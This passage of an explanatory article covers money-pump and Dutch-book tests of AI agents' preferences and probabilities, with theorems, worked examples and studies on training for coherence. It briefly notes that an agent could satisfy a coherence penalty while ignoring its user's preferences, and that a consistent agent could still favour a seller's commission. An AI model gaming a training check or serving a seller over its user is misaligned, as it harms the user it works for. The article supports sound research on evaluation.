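| The goods differ in date or purpose | Swapping back may be sensible | Give every good the same date and purpose |

A model can also pass the test and still be exploitable. If it favours one option only slightly, a small sample may show the opposite preference and hide a cycle. An agent that turns down every offer will pass, but it would be useless to a user who wants it to trade. Goods labelled A, B and C may resemble the textbook puzzle closely enough that the model chooses more carefully than it would between hotel rooms. Display order and wording change so many choices that passing with four wordings is weak evidence that the model would pass with a fifth, and a seller can use any wording.

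## Coherence requirements to build into training

If a test finds an exploitable cycle, the developer can add safeguards around the agent or retrain it to remove the cycle. Retraining usually aims for coherence, which means that the agent's choices could all have come from one utility function, or its probabilities from one probability distribution. The developer can also aim for a weaker requirement, because an agent may be safe from money pumps without being fully coherent.

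### Four guarantees, roughly from weakest to strongest

| Guarantee | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded total loss | Losing more than a set amount | Good trades refused near the limit |
| No profitable loop among listed options | Paying to go round any circle of those options | If the judgments are cyclic, at least one majority loses |
| Choices that fit some utility function | Cyclic choices anywhere in the situations covered | Tastes that depend on the menu |
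| Expected utility | Inconsistent choices between gambles as well | Some sensible attitudes to uncertainty |

An agent's losses can be bounded even if its preferences are inconsistent. A spending cap can limit them from outside, and an agent that learns could limit them by making only a limited number of costly mistakes. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews mentions a similar standard for probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues used in 2016. It requires that no computable trading strategy can earn unlimited profits against them. A bounded loss could still exceed the user's bank balance.

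Expected utility also requires the agent to value each gamble by the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. As Andrews notes, this forbids ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Yet a user may well want an agent to prefer a hotel with a hundred mixed reviews to one with no reviews. The basic version also forbids valuing a dollar more in some circumstances than in others, for example because the user will need more money if they fall ill.

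For an agent that swaps goods with known features, the most important guarantee is that no series of trades can return it to the goods it started with but with less money. A short theorem shows what this requires.

### When no loop is profitable

Draw an arrow for every possible swap and write on it the most the agent would pay to make that swap. A negative number means that the agent would have to receive money. No loop of arrows has a positive total exactly when every option can have a value v such that no payment exceeds the gain in value:

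payment(x → y) ≤ v(y) − v(x)

Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk (2017), in *Interval Orders with Two Interval Lengths*, prove this well-known result with costs in place of payments. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose such values exist. Around a loop, the gains and losses in value cancel out, so the payments cannot add up to more than zero.
2. Suppose no loop has a positive total. Let each option's value be the largest total payment along any route of swaps that ends there, or zero if no route does better. A largest total exists because going round a loop never raises it. The best route to x, followed by the swap from x to y, is also a route to y, so v(y) is at least v(x) plus the payment for that swap.

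The following agent passes. The table shows the most it would pay, in cents, to swap what it holds for each other option.

| Holds | For A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 12 | 5 |
| B | −13 | – | −9 |
| C | −6 | 8 | – |

The best route to C is the direct swap from A, worth 5 cents. The best route to B goes from A through C and is worth 13 cents, one more than the direct swap. The values are therefore 0 for A, 5 for C and 13 for B, and no payment in the table exceeds the gain in value. An adversary that leads the agent from A to C to B collects at most 13 cents, then must pay at least 13 cents to bring the agent back to A.

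By contrast, no such values exist for the cyclic agent described earlier, which would pay up to 5 cents to swap A for C, 8 cents to swap C for B, and 20 cents to swap B for A. C would have to be worth at least 5 cents more than A, B at least 13 cents more than A, and A at least 33 cents more than itself.

With many options, a developer can use a shortest-path method such as Bellman–Ford, which Boyadzhiyska and colleagues suggest for their own problem. The name comes from the usual version, which treats payments as negative costs and looks for the cheapest route. Here, it starts with every value at zero and checks all the arrows in each round. If the value at the end of an arrow is less than the value at its start plus the payment on it, the method raises the end value to that sum. With n options and no profitable loop, the values settle within n − 1 rounds. If one still rises in round n,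 a profitable loop exists. For the agent with the 33-cent loop, A's value rises by 33 cents in every round and never settles. Twenty hotel rooms have 380 arrows, so the check takes at most 7,600 comparisons. Finding the agent's 380 maximum payments takes far longer. *Remarks on the Afriat's theorem and the Monge-Kantorovich problem* (2013) names an alternative, the Warshall–Floyd algorithm, which finds the best route between every pair of options.

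The theorem also has a version for markets. *Non-conservative optimal transport* (2025) uses shortest paths to prove that a consistent set of prices exists exactly when no loop of trades makes a profit.

To repair the cyclic agent, the developer must take at least 33 cents off the loop, but the theorem does not say where.

| Where the 33 cents come off | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| The payment for C when holding A | A, B, C |
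| The payment for B when holding C | C, A, B |
| The payment for A when holding B | B, C, A |
| 11 cents off each | A, C, B |

Taking the same amount off each swap applies the earlier split of a preference matrix, into a ranking and a cycle, to money. All four repairs make the agent equally coherent, so the developer needs a reason other than coherence to choose one.

### From swaps to shopping data

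Developers can apply the same theorem to an agent's purchases without asking for its maximum payments. If the agent buys one basket of goods when another was $1 cheaper, it was willing to pay at least $1 more for the basket it chose. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) describes a consumer who buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when they cost $1 and $2. When the prices are reversed, the consumer buys two of the first and one of the second. Each basket costs $5 when the consumer buys it and would have cost $4 on the other occasion. An arbitrageur can sell the consumer both baskets for $10, buy each one when it costs $4, and keep $2 with no stock left over.

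If no such reordering makes a profit, economists call the purchases cyclically monotone. This holds exactly when the purchases fit a quasilinear utility function, meaning that the consumer acts as if maximizing the dollar value of the goods minus their price. Those dollar values correspond to v in the theorem on swaps.

Lanier and colleagues prove that when a consumer's purchases fail the test, the most an arbitrageur could extract equals the least utility the consumer could have wasted under any quasilinear utility function. In the long run, an arbitrageur who knows only how often each set of prices and each basket occurs earns as much per period as one with perfect foresight.

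But quasilinear utility doesn't allow purchases to change with income. Suppose an agent buys 5 kg of rice at $2 per kg one month and, after its user gets a pay rise, 10 kg at $3 per kg the next. These choices fit an ordinary utility function in which more rice is better. Yet a trader who can store rice could buy 10 kg in the first month and 5 kg in the second for a total of $35, and sell it to the agent for $40. On shopping data, cyclical monotonicity is therefore a stricter requirement than fitting some utility function, so the order of the second and third guarantees is reversed.

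The rice buyer has missed a saving but hasn't paid for a round trip. An agent will never pay for a round trip if it has a fixed utility function over both goods and money and accepts only swaps that raise its utility, because no series of such swaps can end with the same goods and less money.

### Turning axioms into penalties

Andrews proposes using representation theorems to train models toward coherence. Under these theorems, choices satisfy certain axioms exactly when some objective could have produced them. The developer generates artificial choice problems, records the model's answers, and computes a penalty that is zero when the answers are consistent. The developer can then train the model to reduce this penalty alongside other goals. Nobody has to label which answers are right.

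For purchases, the axiom is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Buying one basket when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. Under GARP, no chain of these preferences can lead back to its start if at least one rejected basket cost less than the agent spent. By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function fits them, as long as the agent always prefers some nearby basket to the one it has.

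*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three purchases. The table shows the cost of each basket at each occasion's prices.

| Occasion | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11 (bought) | $8 | $15 |
| 2 | $7 | $9 (bought) | $8 |
| 3 | $12 | $13 | $15 (bought) |

The consumer bought basket 1 when basket 2 was cheaper, then basket 2 when basket 1 was cheaper. This loop violates GARP. Baskets 2 and 3 form another loop, and all three baskets form a third loop.

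The critical cost-efficiency index measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. On the second occasion, basket 1 cost $7 of the $9 budget, or 78%. If every budget shrinks to just under 78%, basket 1 no longer counts as affordable on that occasion and the last loop breaks. (The other two break at 89%, when basket 3 becomes unaffordable.) The index is therefore about 0.78. Andrews's penalty is one minus the index, or 0.22.

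Echenique, Lee and Shum's 2011 money pump index instead measures the share of spending an arbitrageur could keep. For the loop between baskets 1 and 2, the arbitrageur buys basket 2 on the first occasion for $8 and basket 1 on the second for $7. The consumer pays $20 for the two, so the profit is $5, or 25%. The loop between baskets 2 and 3 yields $3 out of $24, or 12.5%. The loop through all three yields $7 out of $35, or 20%. The average across the three loops is about 19%.

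Computing this average exactly is impractical for large datasets, because 25 purchases can form over a trillion loops of length ten alone. Kader estimates it from random samples of loops, a method that took seconds for a set of 396 households whose purchases violated GARP.

The money pump index is easier to interpret, and it is positive exactly when GARP fails. The cost-efficiency index can give a perfect score despite a violation if two baskets cost exactly the same, though random prices make such ties extremely unlikely. But the money pump index can jump when the agent's choices barely change. If a basket becomes slightly too expensive to afford, every loop that relied on it disappears, along with its profit. Andrews uses the cost-efficiency index because it changes smoothly, which suits training better.

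*GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) cautions that this kind of penalty may interfere with training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose its weight, and that the cost-efficiency index is sensitive to how researchers measure choices. An agent can also easily avoid the penalty while ignoring its user's preferences, because always spending a third of its budget on each of three goods satisfies GARP.

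### Measuring incoherent beliefs

Bruno de Finetti's corresponding theorem for beliefs is that stated probabilities fit some probability distribution exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. To find the best Dutch book, Andrews treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. Andrews then uses a linear program to find the stakes that maximize the profit in the worst outcome, with a total stake of at most $1. This maximum is zero if the probabilities are coherent.

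In an example from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a model gave a 40.00% probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in one range and 38.33% that it would fall in the adjacent range. It gave 81.67% for the two ranges combined, although the separate probabilities add up to only 78.33%. Betting a third of a dollar on each separate range and a third of a dollar against the combination earns 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

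Across 15 models tested on 100 such cases, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones were usually more accurate.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on coherence. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, its incoherence almost vanished. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding models for coherence across whole sets of answers, but they did not try it.

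### What training has achieved for beliefs

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained on a signal of this kind. The paper also gives a reason to expect incoherence from ordinary text prediction. Suppose two groups of writers disagree about a claim and tend to write in different styles. The best predictor of their text may give the claim a 60% probability in one style and 40% in the other. These probabilities are correct as forecasts of what a writer would say, but an adversary can profit by betting on the claim at the 40% price and against it at the 60% price.

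The training penalized a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) for the profit an adversary could make when the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation didn't add up to 100%, or when it gave different probabilities for the same claim asked about in two ways. The first attempt made the probabilities for claims and their negations almost perfectly consistent, but half the runs failed in other ways. Some models gave every claim a probability of 50%, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but didn't match the facts.

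Dragonevskiy then added a calibration term, which rewards accurate probabilities on claims known to be true or false. The table shows the guaranteed profit per unit staked, as a median for negations and a mean for formats.

| Training | Claim and negation | Two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, calibration and arbitrage penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

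The full method did not reduce accuracy (85% on new facts, compared with 83% for training on facts only). Without the arbitrage penalty, calibration did not reduce the inconsistency between formats. The gains also extended to a logical pattern that the penalty did not cover, such as inferring that A is taller than C because A is taller than B and B is taller than C.

A method that needed less compute left the model unchanged and adjusted its stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. This raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on claims paired with their negations. It lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on the same claims posed in two formats, which can happen when making two estimates agree moves the more accurate one toward the less accurate one.

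The results were weaker for a model with seven billion parameters. Negations became consistent, but inconsistency between formats fell by a factor of 1.9, just short of the target of two, and accuracy on facts dropped to 51% in one run in four. Before this training, the model was already nearly certain about most claims, which made it look coherent on several of the tests. A coherence score therefore needs a measure of accuracy beside it.

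### What training has achieved for preferences

Success with probabilities does not show that a model will stop trading in circles. The evidence on preferences is thinner, and the most positive result comes from predicting human choices. Aguiar and Kashaev fine-tuned Chronos-2, a model that forecasts data over time, on 50,000 simulated consumers whose purchases satisfied GARP, then used it to predict the choices of 154 real people in an experiment. Its errors were 31% lower than before fine-tuning for the next choice and 17–18% lower over longer periods, even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP. Chronos-2 predicted choices but made none of its own, so the experiment does not test its preferences.

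Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned open-weight language models toward chosen utility functions for financial assets, and the models followed those functions on menus that were not in the training data. This suggests that a developer can teach an agent consistent values that carry over to similar choices. But if a trained model remains as sensitive to labels and menu positions as the original models, a seller who controls how the offers appear could still exploit it.

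Models may also become more coherent as they become more capable, without special training. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models on a set of Quora questions and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones (a correlation of −0.67). Excluding models that strongly favoured one position reduced the correlation to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On a set of work tasks, there was little sign of a trend after the same exclusion.

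None of these studies trained a model on cyclic human judgments, added a penalty for profitable loops, and then tried to pump it.

### Passing a finite check

The theorem on swaps covers only the options on the list. Suppose the agent values A at 0, C at 5 and B at 13 cents, and a new hotel, D, opens. If the agent would pay 4 cents to swap B for D and 1 cent to swap D for A, an adversary can lead it from A to C to B to D and back to A, collecting 18 cents. The old values are still consistent with one another, but the payments for swaps involving D are inconsistent with them. An agent that computes one value for each new option, and never pays more for a swap than the gain in value, avoids this problem by construction.

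New wordings create the same problem if the agent treats two descriptions of the same room as different goods. Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways during training and counting contradictions between the answers. This helps with the wordings the developer thought of. Averages can also hide gaps. In ladder tests, Ajayi and colleagues found a clear tendency to prefer better versions of an outcome 77% of the time, but far fewer cases were free of dips.

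Coherence tests of beliefs have the same limit. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model's current forecast matches the average forecast it expects to make after seeing new data. Passing this test for one question and one kind of data guarantees nothing about others. If the two forecasts differ by up to 25 percentage points on some event, an adversary could extract at most 20% of the model's initial wealth for certain. But the paper calls incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict". In its experiments, when incoherence changed a decision, the resulting loss depended mainly on how accurate the model was.

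Coherence also does not guarantee that the agent's values are good. A shopping agent that always prefers the hotel paying the seller the largest commission has perfectly consistent preferences. No adversary can money-pump it, but its user overpays on every booking.

### Whom the repair overrules

Every ranking must contradict at least one of the three majorities in the running example. The best ranking, A > B > C, gives 60% of annotators the option they like less when the choice is between A and C. If the three pairs come up equally often, this ranking satisfies 60% of annotators on average, compared with 66.7% for following each majority. The scalar reward's ranking, A > C > B, which no annotator holds, satisfies even fewer on average.

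For an agent that can spend money, there is a good case for accepting the loss. If an adversary leads the agent through the full cycle, the 60% who prefer C to A end up with A minus three fees. Everyone prefers A to A−, so the repair protects a unanimous preference by overriding a 60% majority. The repair also works in every session without a record of past trades.

The case for keeping the cycle is strongest when the agent only answers questions and never trades. The cycle then accurately records what people want, and removing it makes some answers worse without preventing any trading loss. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a proof by Gölz and colleagues that fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to people who disagree causes an unavoidable loss of welfare. Nash learning keeps the worst-case welfare loss as low as any method can. Cycles in a model's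 own choices may also be worth keeping if they reflect several reasonable points of view. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports that models with different overall rankings of moral dilemmas can still share some underlying orderings, which a single ranking would hide.

A trading agent could also keep the cyclic preferences, with a spending cap and a memory rule to limit losses. This makes sense if most sellers are honest and most offers come one at a time, because a user choosing once between A and C is more likely to get the one they prefer. But the protection depends on the cap, the log and the payment service working every time. If the sums are large or the agent forgets between sessions, it is safer to give the agent consistent values for the goods it trades. The same model can still use the cyclic judgments when it writes answers.

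The developer can often avoid the conflict by having the agent ask the user. In the running example, an agent that works for one annotator can find out which of the three rankings applies with at most two questions. If the user prefers B to A, the ranking is B, C, A. If not, asking the user to choose between A and C identifies which of the other two rankings applies. The agent can then follow the user's own ranking, which avoids both a cycle and overruling the user.
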